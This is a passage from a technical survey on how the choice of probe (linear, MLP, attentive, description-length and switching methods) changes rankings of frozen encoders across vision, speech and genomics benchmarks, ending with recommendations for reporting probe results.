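Even with LayerNorm, the raw state at the end of the sentence gave an MCC of exactly 0.000 on CoLA with all three seeds. In a further check, a trained probe classified all 1,043 validation sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that weren't. Wagh and Singh explain that the states for different sentences point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so the probe receives a nearly constant input.

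Their other results make this explanation doubtful. The same kind of state gave 79.0% accuracy on sentence sentiment classification, only 1.5 points below the block outputs, so the probe can tell some states apart. The block outputs also had an average similarity of 0.9999 on another dataset, yet they scored 0.246 on CoLA. LayerNorm normalizes each vector separately, so it doesn't remove what all the vectors share. Rescaling each dimension across sentences would remove it and enlarge the small differences that remain. Until someone tries that, and more than one learning rate, the zero may reflect the probe as much as the representation. Perfect agreement between seeds can't settle this, because every seed used the same settings.

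The penalty on large weights needs tuning as well. Ledneva and colleagues trained their linear probe with five penalties, the largest 10,000 times the smallest, and kept the normalisation the same. With all the labels, the rankings under different penalties correlated at 0.766 on average and 0.436 at worst. Changing the penalty therefore changed the rankings more than replacing the linear probe with an MLP had. They point out that the worst disagreements involve extreme penalties, but some models were much more sensitive to the penalty than others.

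| Average MCC | Linear, standard settings | Linear, best of five penalties | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENERATOR 3B | 0.605 | 0.603 | 0.609 |
| LucaOne | 0.573 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| GROVER | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.477 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.427 | 0.462 | 0.479 |

(The first two columns come from separate experiments, which would explain why GENERATOR 3B's best score is slightly below its standard one.)

If each model gets its own best penalty, LucaOne moves from third place to first within the same probe family. HyenaDNA gains 0.035 from a better penalty alone, about two thirds of what it gains from the MLP. Part of the apparent benefit of nonlinearity may therefore have come from poor tuning of the linear probe. The figures in the middle column are slightly optimistic because they are the best of the reported results. A proper comparison would choose each penalty on validation data, with the same number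 of attempts for every encoder.

When the probe had one labelled example per class, the penalty hardly mattered, and all the rankings had correlations of at least 0.982. Ledneva and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the representations determines the order. But with one example from each of two classes, logistic regression puts its boundary halfway between the two examples whatever the penalty, so the rankings on such tasks would agree even if the representations were useless.

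### When the task changes too

A reversal in rankings is hard to explain if the task changed along with the probe. Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019) argued in *Probing the State of the Art* that linear probes are a poor way to rank self-supervised encoders. They first trained linear probes to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR datasets. They then used a much larger probe on the same pretrained encoders to find when actions start and end in videos. This probe shrank each encoder's outputs to 400 numbers with a small convolutional network and passed them to a Boundary Sensitive Network, which proposes video segments that may contain an action.

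ResNet was trained with labels, and the other three encoders in the table were self-supervised. The video scores are average recall, roughly the share of true actions that the probe finds with 50 proposals.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10, linear (%) | Thumos14 videos, large probe (%) | Gymnastics videos, large probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 90.5 | 16.5 | 26.7 |
| AMDIM | 87.7 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| TimeCycle | 67.2 | 10.1 | 29.4 |
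| CorrFlow | 59.7 | 6.0 | 35.1 |

The large probe's ranking on the gymnastics videos is the exact opposite of the linear probe's ranking on CIFAR-10. Resnick and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the weakness of linear probes. But on Thumos14, the large probe gives the same order as the linear probe on CIFAR-10, so the dataset must matter too. The rankings also depend on the number of proposals. With 1,000 instead of 50, ResNet comes first on the gymnastics videos and third on Thumos14.

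Even the representations differed between the tasks, since CorrFlow produced 4,096 numbers for a CIFAR image and 225,280 for a video frame. To isolate the effect of the probe, researchers would have to change it while keeping the task, the labels and the encoder's outputs the same.

Resnick and colleagues came closest to this when they also trained the video probe without the network that shrinks the outputs. TimeCycle and AMDIM then learned nothing useful, despite being tuned as much as the others, so their failure is weak evidence of how they rank. The other two, ResNet and CorrFlow, ranked in the same order under both versions of the probe on both video datasets with 50, 100 or 200 proposals. With 500 or 1,000, their order reversed in three of the four comparisons, each time with a gap of at most 3.1 points under the version that shrinks the outputs.

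## Scores that cover several probe capacities

An experiment with a single probe ranks representations only for that probe's family, however carefully researchers tune and repeat it. Researchers can instead train probes of many sizes and report the loss at each. Alternatively, they can allow probes of any size and score each representation by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, so that a more complex probe is favored only if it reduces that number.

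### Drawing a loss-capacity curve

Eastwood and colleagues drew loss-capacity curves for probes that had to predict the known factors that fully describe each image in MPI3D-Real and Cars3D. MPI3D-Real contains about a million photographs of a robotic arm holding an object. Its seven factors are the object's colour, shape and size, the camera's height, the background colour and two rotations of the arm. Cars3D contains about 17,500 rendered images of cars, and its factors are camera elevation, viewing angle and type of car.

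To draw a curve, they chose a probe family and a list of increasing capacities, trained a probe at each capacity, and plotted its loss on test data. They did this for three families:

| Probe family | How it predicts | How its capacity grows |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | A linear probe first, then two hidden layers | Each layer widens from 2 to 512 times the number of factors |
| Random Fourier features | A linear classifier on fixed, random nonlinear functions of the representation | From 16 to 131,072 random functions |
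| Random forest | An average over 100 decision trees | Trees deepen from 1 level to 32 |

The crossings with the slightly noisy labels appeared in all three families and on both datasets. Another artificial representation, in which every number was a weighted sum of all the true factors, behaved differently in each family. A linear probe can undo this mixing, so the MLP curve was close to zero from the start. But a decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold and needs many such comparisons to approximate a sum, so the random forest's loss started high and fell only as the trees got deeper.

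### Explicitness

A curve is hard to put in a leaderboard, so Eastwood and colleagues summarise it with a score called explicitness:

E = 1 − A / (½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)).

A is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the representation's own lowest loss. The smallest and largest capacities are κ₁ and κ_T, ℓ_b is the loss from guessing, and ℓ* is the best possible loss, usually zero. The denominator is the area of a triangle, and A would equal it if the loss fell in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grew. Explicitness is 1 if the smallest probe already reaches the representation's lowest loss, 0 if the loss falls in that straight line, and negative if the loss stays high until the probes are large.

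Explicitness can't rank representations by itself, because it measures each loss curve from that curve's own lowest point. Suppose guessing gives a loss of 1 and there are five evenly spaced capacities. Representation P has losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, while Q has a loss of 0.4 at every capacity. P's area is 0.25 and the triangle's is 2, so P's explicitness is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. Q's curve never falls, so its area is zero and its explicitness is a perfect 1, although P has the lower loss at every capacity. Eastwood and colleagues report explicitness next to informativeness, which is 1 minus the lowest loss at any capacity. Informativeness is 1 for P and 0.6 for Q.

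The table shows their results on MPI3D-Real. The VAEs compress each photograph into ten numbers, and the β-VAE is a variant designed to keep the factors more separate. The ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet and outputs 512 numbers.

| Representation | Informativeness, MLP | Explicitness, MLP | Explicitness, random features | Explicitness, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
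| Mixed labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Pixels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Explicitness covers many probe capacities, but it still depends on the probe family. ResNet-18 leads the VAE by 0.11 with MLP probes and trails it by 0.11 with random features. The ranking also reverses on Cars3D, where ResNet-18 scores 0.86 to the VAE's 0.80 with MLPs, but 0.65 to 0.87 with random features. Standard deviations over three runs were below 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversals.

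Explicitness also tends to favour wide representations. Eastwood and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders with different numbers of outputs:

| Numbers per image | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The rise from 0.74 to 0.93 is uneven. The narrowest autoencoder's five numbers preserve much less about the seven factors, so its curve has a high floor, like Q's. That may be why it scores slightly higher than the next two. The widest ones score well because their loss is already low with a linear probe. But a linear probe on 500 numbers has about 100 times as many weights as one on five, and the capacity axis leaves out these extra weights because, for MLPs, it counts only the parameters beyond the linear probe. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge this and report the size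 of each representation as a separate score.

The scale of the capacity axis also affects the score. In an MLP with two wide hidden layers, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the upper half of the width range takes up about three quarters of a linear axis but far less of a logarithmic one. When Eastwood and colleagues computed explicitness on both scales, the ranking stayed essentially the same, except that raw pixels changed position when the probes were MLPs.

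### Does explicitness predict anything?

To see whether explicitness is useful, Eastwood and colleagues made 14 new tasks from the seven factors. Half the tasks were to predict a weighted sum of the factors, and half were to predict whether one factor was above its median. They scored 30 autoencoders and VAEs on these tasks with linear probes. Average performance correlated at 0.96 with explicitness and only 0.47 with informativeness. With random forests of limited depth, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.40.

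This is weaker support than it looks, because the curve begins with a linear probe on the factors and the new tasks use linear probes on simple functions of the same factors. A strong correlation is therefore unsurprising. A better test would be whether explicitness predicts the results better than the linear probe's loss does, but the comparison didn't include that loss. The 30 models also cover only six designs, with five repeats of each.

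Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied explicitness to language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's hidden state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one concept. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained probes to recover these four properties. Informativeness and explicitness were both high. But changing the number most closely associated with one property often changed the model's behaviour on others. Explicitness measures how easily a probe can read a property, so a high score doesn't guarantee that someone can control that property separately.

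### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, use a similar plot but measure the complexity of each trained probe. They train many probes on a representation and plot accuracy against complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. The area under this curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, gives one score per representation, though Pimentel and colleagues advise always showing the curve with it.

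One complexity measure is the nuclear norm, which adds up the singular values of a linear probe's weight matrix, but it depends on the scale of the representation. If every number in a representation were ten times larger, the probe could make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, and would appear simpler. Another measure avoids this problem by retraining the probe on shuffled training labels and measuring how many of them it can fit. If the extra weights that come with a wide representation make memorising easier, its probes count as more complex.

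With the nuclear norm, fastText vectors and vectors that only identify the word were both, oddly, more accurate than BERT at part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every level of complexity. The task may be too easy, because looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data gets 86% right in English. Pimentel and colleagues recommend a harder task, recovering the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. With the memory-based measure, BERT's hypervolume on that task was 0.57 in English, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

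### Paying for complexity in bits

With a frontier, someone still has to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Description length measures both in bits, so the two can be added. Suppose Alice has a set of representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, each label takes about as many bits as the probe's log loss on it. But Bob has no labels to train a probe with, so Alice would also have to send the probe's weights.

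Prequential coding avoids sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on an architecture, the initial weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next few. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits sent is the description length. A large probe that overfits predicts the next labels poorly, so it needs more bits early on. It can make up for those extra bits later if it learns something that a smaller probe can't.

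Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used this method on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. They sent 950,028 training labels in 11 blocks. The first block, 0.1% of the data, took log₂ 45 = 5.5 bits per label because there were 45 possible tags. Each later block roughly doubled the total sent, so the last contained half of all the labels. Their main probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They also ran the control task, which gives every word a random tag.

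| ELMo layer | Real tags: accuracy (%) | Random tags: accuracy (%) | Real tags: thousands of bits | Random tags: thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take far more bits because the probe needs many more examples to learn them. Layers 1 and 2 are only 0.2 points apart in accuracy on real tags, while layer 1's code is about a sixth shorter. (Selectivity, by contrast, favoured layer 2 in part-of-speech tagging.)

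The order of the layers was also more stable by description length than by accuracy. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%). Their description lengths differed clearly with all five seeds. Voita and Titov then tried ten MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On real tags, the description length was 87,000 to 96,000 bits for layer 1, 107,000 to 116,000 for layer 2, and 163,000 to 173,000 for layer 0, so the ranges did not overlap.

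That shows stability within one family of probes, since all ten were MLPs with the same vector as input. The description length of the random tags was much less stable. On layer 1, it ranged from 477,000 bits with the best of the ten probes to 790,000 with the worst.

Voita and Titov compared prequential coding with a variational code, in which Alice sends the weights as well as the labels. Before training, she and Bob agree on a prior, a probability distribution over the weights. Weights that are less likely under the prior take more bits to send. Training minimises the total number of bits for weights and labels, which removes unneeded units. The probes of layer 1 started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and training left 55 and 35 units for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

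Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, which is true for the layers in the table, but their results on seven other sets of labels include a few exceptions. For named entities and for relations between words, the variational code is shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2, while the prequential code is shorter on layer 2. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code is slightly shorter on layer 2 of a randomly initialised ELMo than on layer 2 of the trained one (54,300 bits to 56,800), but the prequential code is considerably shorter on the trained layer (55,000 bits to 65,000).

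Pimentel and colleagues object to the variational approach because a researcher could choose a prior that favours their preferred probes. Prequential coding requires no explicit prior over weights, but the architecture, initial weights and training procedure have much the same effect, because they determine which patterns a probe learns from few examples.

### A worked example with four blocks

Rankings based on description length with one probe can still reverse when the probe changes. For example, two representations, A and B, might be compared on 400 labels split into four blocks of 100. The table gives the average number of bits per label in each block, using probes trained on the labels from earlier blocks.

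| Representation and probe | Labels 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 |
| A, MLP | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 |
| B, linear | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 330 |
| B, MLP | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 180 |
| A, best in each block | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 |
| B, best in each block | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 170 |

Representation A scores 130 bits better than representation B with a linear probe, but B scores 70 bits better with an MLP. A's information is easier to use, but B contains more information that the MLP can extract once it has enough labels.

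If Alice can use the better probe for each block, A needs 200 bits and B needs 170, so B wins by 30. For B, she uses the linear probe on the first block and the MLP afterwards. B's total is too low because it leaves out the bits needed to find out which probe is better, which neither Alice nor Bob knows in advance, and to tell Bob which one Alice is using.

### Readout model switching

*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* gives a way to include that cost. It trains a whole set of K probes side by side and gives each a weight, which is the current probability that it is the best one to use. The weights start out equal. For each label, the algorithm goes through the following steps:

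1. Move a small share of the weight between probes, in case the best one has changed.
2. Ask every probe for its prediction and average the predictions using the weights.
3. Reveal the label, and add −log₂ of the probability that the average gave it to the total.
4. Multiply each probe's weight by the probability it gave to the label, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Train every probe on the new label together with the earlier ones.

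Suppose two probes have equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the correct label. The average is 0.75, so encoding the label takes 0.42 bits. The weights then become 0.6 and 0.4, so the next prediction relies more on the first probe.

The first step uses a rule called Fixed Share. At label t, the chance of a new draw is (m − 1)/t, where m is a setting the researcher chooses, so switches become less likely as labels accumulate. Each draw gives all K probes the same chance, including the current one. Without this step, the method would assume that a single probe is best throughout, and a large probe that did badly at first would have to make up its entire early loss before it got much weight. The paper found that leaving out the switches gave much longer codes.

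In the worked example, K is 2, and m can also be set to 2. Choosing the linear probe at the start has a probability of one half, which adds 1 bit. Switching to the MLP at label 101 has a probability of 1/202, which adds 7.7 bits. Not switching at any of the other labels adds another 4.1 bits in total. This sequence of probes therefore adds about 13 bits, which brings the total to 183. Other sequences also contribute to the average, so B's total is at most 183 bits. If every label takes its block's average number of bits, A's total is at least 200, because no probe on A ever does better than 0.5 bits per label. B therefore still ranks above A when the bits for the switch are included.

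The ranking still depends on the number of labels. After 200 labels, A has used 100 bits and B has used 140, even with the best probe in each block and no bits added for switching. Their totals don't become equal until label 325. An evaluator who allows switching doesn't have to choose between the linear probe and the MLP, but still has to choose how many labels to count.

The charge for switching is small on large datasets. For one collection of image datasets, *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* used eight architectures, from a linear probe to an MLP with seven hidden layers, each with 576 training settings, for a total of 4,608 probes. The paper's formula puts an upper limit on the cost of ten switches among K probes over N labels:

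11 log K + 10 log(N/10).

With natural logarithms, this gives a limit of 178 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, or 0.3% of the total description length of 55,906 for a supervised ResNet-50. For Flowers102, which has 2,040 images, the limit is 146, about 8% of the total for DINO. The size of the probe set could therefore affect a close comparison on small datasets.

The order of the labels also changes the length of a prequential code, because it determines what the probes learn first. Across five random orders of CIFAR-100, the code length for the same ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 134, while the code lengths for the representations ranked just above and below it were more than 4,000 away. This check covered one encoder on one dataset, and label order could still change the ranking of representations with closer code lengths.

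### Six encoders on 19 datasets

The collection is called VTAB and has 19 classification datasets. Some contain natural photographs, others contain specialised images such as satellite pictures, and the rest test structure, such as the number of objects in a scene. The paper ranked six encoders on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better. The linear and MLP columns rank encoders by accuracy, and the MLP column uses the best of several depths. The switching column ranks them by description length. Each encoder's position in a column is in brackets.

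| Encoder | Linear | MLP | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B | 2.26 (1) | 1.84 (1) | 1.89 (1) |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 2.37 (2) | 2.63 (2) | 2.53 (2) |
| MAE, ViT-B | 3.84 (4) | 3.24 (3) | 3.79 (3) |
| Supervised, ViT-B | 4.18 (5) | 4.21 (4) | 4.16 (4) |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 4.53 (6) | 4.63 (6) | 4.21 (5) |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 3.82 (3) | 4.45 (5) | 4.42 (6) |

DINO and BYOL take the first two places in every column. Most of the movement comes from the supervised ResNet-50, which drops from third with a linear probe to fifth with MLPs and sixth with switching. Spearman's correlation with the switching order is 0.94 for the MLP order and 0.66 for the linear one.

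The paper presents these changes as evidence that accuracy is an inconsistent way to choose an encoder, but its own significance test doesn't support the individual swaps. The Nemenyi test treats two average ranks as different only if the gap exceeds

q √(r(r + 1)/(6N)),

where r is the number of encoders, N is the number of datasets and q is a constant that depends on the confidence level. With r = 6, N = 19 and the paper's q of 3.12, the threshold is 1.894. The widest gap between any two encoders that swap places is 1.21, between MAE and the supervised ResNet-50 with MLPs. With a linear probe, the same two encoders were only 0.02 apart.

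The constant looks too large. It should grow with the number of encoders, but the paper uses 3.12 whether it compares six encoders or twelve. Standard tables give about 2.59 for six encoders at the same confidence level, which lowers the threshold to 1.57. Every gap involved in a swap is still smaller than that. However, the lower threshold affects another of the paper's conclusions, that BYOL is better than the other two ResNet-50 encoders. With switching, BYOL leads them by 1.68 and 1.89, which is below the paper's threshold but above the lower one.

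A second comparison, of 12 encoders of different sizes, had a threshold of 3.65. MAE's ViT-L came first with MLPs (average rank 2.53) but third with a linear probe (3.42) and with switching (3.74). A ResNet-101 pretrained with BYOL came first with both the linear probe (2.84) and switching (3.05). The paper explains that an encoder which does well with deep probes must also do well with few labels to justify the probes' extra capacity. The score should work this way, but the differences in average rank between encoders that swapped places are again all below the threshold. The changes in order could therefore be a real effect of the probe or due to chance.

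The type of dataset had a larger effect. With switching, MAE's ViT-B had the worst average rank of the six encoders on natural photographs (5.71) but the second best on structured datasets (2.38). Its average rank on natural photographs was 4.14 worse than DINO's, a gap well above the paper's threshold of 3.12 for that group.

The weights also show which probe works best for each representation at each number of labels. On natural photographs, the best probe was usually linear or an MLP with one hidden layer. On structured datasets, it usually had three or more hidden layers, regardless of how the encoder was pretrained. A benchmark made up of natural photographs could therefore make linear probes look more adequate than they are.

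Fine-tuning can be compared on the same scale, because prequential coding gives worse scores to methods that learn slowly. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, fine-tuning BYOL's ResNet-50 became worthwhile only after about 800,000 labels. On PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue images, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on BYOL's outputs after about 150,000 labels.

### What researchers still have to choose

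The choice of which probes to include matters most, because the score leaves out any information that none of them can use. On VTAB, every probe was linear or an MLP. Attentive probes greatly improved MAE's results on ImageNet, and adding them might raise its rank on VTAB too. Researchers could keep adding probes, but each one needs training, so finding the best one takes more compute as the set grows.

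Averaging over probes also requires a prior, which is an estimate of how likely each probe is to be useful, made before seeing the labels. The paper gave all 4,608 probes equal weight. It set m to 2 for ImageNet and 11 for VTAB because these values gave the shortest codes overall, without counting the bits needed to encode that choice. Explicitness needs a scale for capacity instead of a prior. Measuring MLPs by parameter count will produce different curves than measuring them by depth, even when the experiments are the same.

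Description length also requires log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A correct label given a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits, roughly as much as 66 correct labels given 0.9 each. This makes sense for a medical system that has to report reliable probabilities, but less so for a photo search that only needs the best match. According to the paper, extending switching to other measures, such as the share of wrong answers, would need careful thought.

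Finally, the total description length depends on the number of labeled examples. Surplus description length depends instead on a target loss, which the evaluator also has to choose.

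## How to report representation quality

A benchmark's organisers usually choose one probe for everyone, and developers then build encoders that do well with it. Zaiem and colleagues warn that this can lead researchers to discard an encoder that does badly with the standard probe but would do well with another. Nobody can see this problem on the leaderboard, because the discarded encoders never appear there.

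### How a probe shapes the encoder

Bachman, Hjelm and Buchwalter (2019), in *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views*, introduced the image encoder AMDIM and reported linear and MLP scores side by side. Their best model classified 68.1% of ImageNet images correctly with a linear probe and 69.5% with an MLP. With a smaller model, they also removed parts of the training method one at a time to see which mattered most. Two of the removals change order between the probes:

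| Version | Linear (%) | MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| Without random colour changes | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Without the terms that stabilise training | 57.2 | 59.5 |

The stabilising terms look more important than the colour changes with the linear probe, but less important with the MLP. The gaps are only 0.5 and 0.7 points, and Bachman and colleagues give no repeated runs, so the reversal may be due to chance. But developers make many decisions based on gaps this small, usually with one probe.

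In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) show in theory why the best design depends on the probe. They start from the groups of inputs that pretraining treats as equivalent, such as different crops of the same photograph. Any later task must give all members of a group the same label, but can assign labels to the groups in any way. They then ask what a representation needs for a probe to solve every such task perfectly.

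Suppose there are four groups: cats, dogs, oranges and lemons. An encoder with two outputs could place them at the corners of a square, with cats diagonally opposite oranges. A linear probe can pick out any one group, but it can't separate cats and oranges from dogs and lemons, for the same reason that it can't compute XOR. With three outputs, the encoder can place the groups at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a flat boundary can divide them in any way. In general, linear probes need at least K − 1 dimensions to divide K groups in every possible way. An unrestricted probe needs only one, because the groups can be placed at different points on a line. The number an MLP needs depends on its capacity.

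Real data contains too many groups for any practical encoder to be wide enough for every task, but the theory still predicts that extra width should help linear probes more than MLPs. Dubois and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Widening the output of a ResNet-18 from 512 to 2,048 numbers raised linear accuracy by 1.8 points with one pretraining method and 2.4 with another. The gains were smaller when they used MLP probes and pretraining designed for them. A linear probe on the wider output also has four times as many weights, which may account for some of its gain. Developers judged by linear accuracy therefore have more reason to build wide encoders than those judged by MLP accuracy.

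The theory also covers the small network that sits on top of an encoder during pretraining and is thrown away afterwards. It says that this network, on one side of the training objective, should have the same architecture as the eventual probe. Dubois and colleagues tried a linear version and an MLP with two hidden layers:

| Encoder pretrained for | Probe | All labels (%) | 10 labels per class (%) |
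|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Linear | 45.9 | 25.3 |
| Linear probes | MLP | 46.4 | 25.6 |
| MLP probes | MLP | 47.5 | 26.1 |

With an MLP probe, pretraining the encoder for MLPs added 1.1 points, about twice the gain from changing only the probe. The comparison doesn't include that encoder with a linear probe, so it doesn't show whether switching probes would reverse the two encoders' ranking.

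### Letting entrants choose the probe

One remedy is to let each entrant choose a probe that suits their encoder. In *SUPERB*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) described a "constrained track", in which all encoders stay frozen and use the same decoders, and promised a later unconstrained track for any approach, including fine-tuning. Zaiem and colleagues report that by 2023 SUPERB offered two tracks with a free choice of decoder, one of which limited the decoder's capacity, but neither had received any submissions.

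The fixed decoders remained popular. The 2024 evaluation by Yang and colleagues tested 33 encoders, including 14 new submissions from other groups, using the same decoder for every encoder on a given task. Entrants probably had little reason to use the open tracks, since a score with a new decoder can't be compared directly with existing scores.

The multilingual version gave entrants more freedom. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which entrants could use almost any model, data or training method, provided that the system ran offline within about 46 GB of GPU memory. Three teams submitted five systems, and all five ranked above the organisers' baselines. Because these results compare whole systems, a team could win through better training data or a better decoder, so its rank is weak evidence of how good its encoder is.

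The music benchmark MARBLE has three tracks that differ in how much entrants can change. The unconstrained track allows fine-tuning, the semi-constrained track requires a frozen encoder, and the constrained track also standardises the settings and limits how many an entrant can search. The semi-constrained track comes closest to scoring a representation with its best probe, but the result still depends on how thoroughly each entrant searched for that probe.

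### Matching the probe to the claim

Someone choosing an encoder for a product should test it with the head the product will use, trained on as many labels as the product will have. With the speech encoder MMS, Shi and colleagues got an average character error rate of 24.7% from a decoder with 6 million parameters and 16.6% from one with 100 million. But for 20 languages with only five training recordings each, the smaller decoder did slightly better (31.0% versus 32.6%).

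If the product's developers can afford to fine-tune the encoder, they should compare encoders that way too. Shi and colleagues' results for MMS and XLS-R show how much this can matter:

| Use of the encoder | XLS-R, error (%) | MMS, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, small decoder | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| Frozen, best large decoder | 16.9 | 16.6 |
| Middle layers fine-tuned, small decoder | 18.5 | 15.5 |
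| All layers fine-tuned, small decoder | 15.8 | 27.4 |

The encoders are nearly tied when frozen, but MMS leads by 3 points when the middle layers are trained, and XLS-R leads by 11.6 points when all layers are. MMS's 27.4% in the last case probably comes from poor training, since full fine-tuning with a different decoder gave 15.9%. A developer using the recipe that gave 27.4% would still get that result unless they noticed the problem and changed the recipe.

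A claim that a representation makes information accessible needs a weak probe chosen in advance, and the baselines need the same probe and tuning. The accurate wording is "a linear probe can recover the speaker's identity from this layer with 1,000 labels", rather than "this layer contains the speaker's identity".

Researchers comparing pretraining methods need several probe families, because no single user's needs determine which probe is right. Those families should differ in what they can read or compute as well as in size. Tsai and colleagues roughly halved and doubled their decoders for speech translation, speech recognition on unfamiliar data and the separation of overlapping voices, and the encoder rankings hardly changed. They concluded that relative performance doesn't depend on the decoder's architecture, but they had mostly changed its size. Zaiem and colleagues changed the type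 of decoder and found much larger effects on most tasks. A linear probe and an attentive probe would therefore make a more informative pair than two MLPs of different widths.

### What to state

A reader needs the following to interpret a comparison of frozen encoders:

- The probe's architecture, depth, width and number of trained parameters.
- Which outputs and layers it reads, and how it combines them.
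- How many settings the researchers tried for each encoder, and which data they used to choose among them.
- The number of labels, in total and per class.
- The same probe's scores on simple baselines, including an untrained encoder.
- The number of random seeds, what changed between them, and an interval for each difference that the paper relies on.
- Scores under at least two probe families, with the rank correlation between them and the pairs that swap.

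Naming the probe family isn't enough to identify the probe. The attentive probes in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* range from a single learned query to V-JEPA's probe, which is equivalent to a transformer block.

The tuning budget matters because encoders need different settings. When Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate for speaker identification, the best rate for HuBERT Base made training fail completely for the other three encoders.

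Most of this fits in a short table. The example below uses invented numbers for a task with 100 classes and 50,000 labels. The input to both probes is the average of the last layer's 768-dimensional patch vectors. The researchers tried 20 settings for each combination of encoder and probe on validation data, and repeated the training with five different draws of labelled images.

| | Linear | MLP, 512 hidden units |
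|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 76,900 | 445,028 |
| Encoder A, accuracy | 74.2% | 76.0% |
| Encoder B, accuracy | 71.6% | 76.3% |
| A minus B, with 95% interval | 2.6 (1.5 to 3.7) | −0.3 (−1.3 to 0.7) |
| Untrained encoder, accuracy | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| Rank correlation across all eight encoders tested | 0.90 | 0.90 |

This result supports the claim "With 50,000 labels, A is better than B under linear probes on averaged patches; the order is unresolved under MLPs." It doesn't support "the ranking reverses", because the MLP interval includes zero. It also doesn't show that A's pretraining method is better, because the comparison includes only one encoder from each method. The correlation of 0.90 describes the eight encoders as a group, so it doesn't determine the order of A and B. A's lead fell from 2.6 points under the linear probe to −0.3 under the MLP, but the researchers would need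 an interval for that change to claim that B benefits more than A from the MLP.

### Cost, choice and the leaderboard

The most practical objection to a second probe family is the extra compute it requires. Yang and colleagues call using several decoders per task "computationally infeasible" for SUPERB. Their benchmark has 33 encoders, 14 tasks that need a trained decoder and up to seven learning rates, which comes to about 3,200 training runs. Adding a second decoder for every task could double that number.

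Probing takes much less compute when the probe reads one vector per input, because researchers can run the frozen encoder once and store its outputs. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, storing one 768-number vector per image takes about 2 GB at 16-bit precision. An MLP probe can reuse the vectors saved for the linear probe. Storing all 196 patch vectors per image for an attentive probe takes about 386 GB, and storing the outputs of all 12 layers of a Base speech encoder for 100 hours of audio takes about 330 GB. Researchers would also have to rerun the encoder each time training randomly changes an input.

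Researchers can also use the second family on only part of a benchmark. Ledneva and colleagues ran their MLP check on 11 models and 13 tasks, or 143 of the 4,000 combinations in GENEB. Researchers who claim only that their new encoder beats one rival need the second probe for just those two encoders. Another option is a smaller benchmark. *MiniSUPERB* (2023) reports that it can approximate the rankings in a larger SUPERB competition, and the compute saved could be used to run another decoder. But the ranking it aims to reproduce depends on particular decoders.

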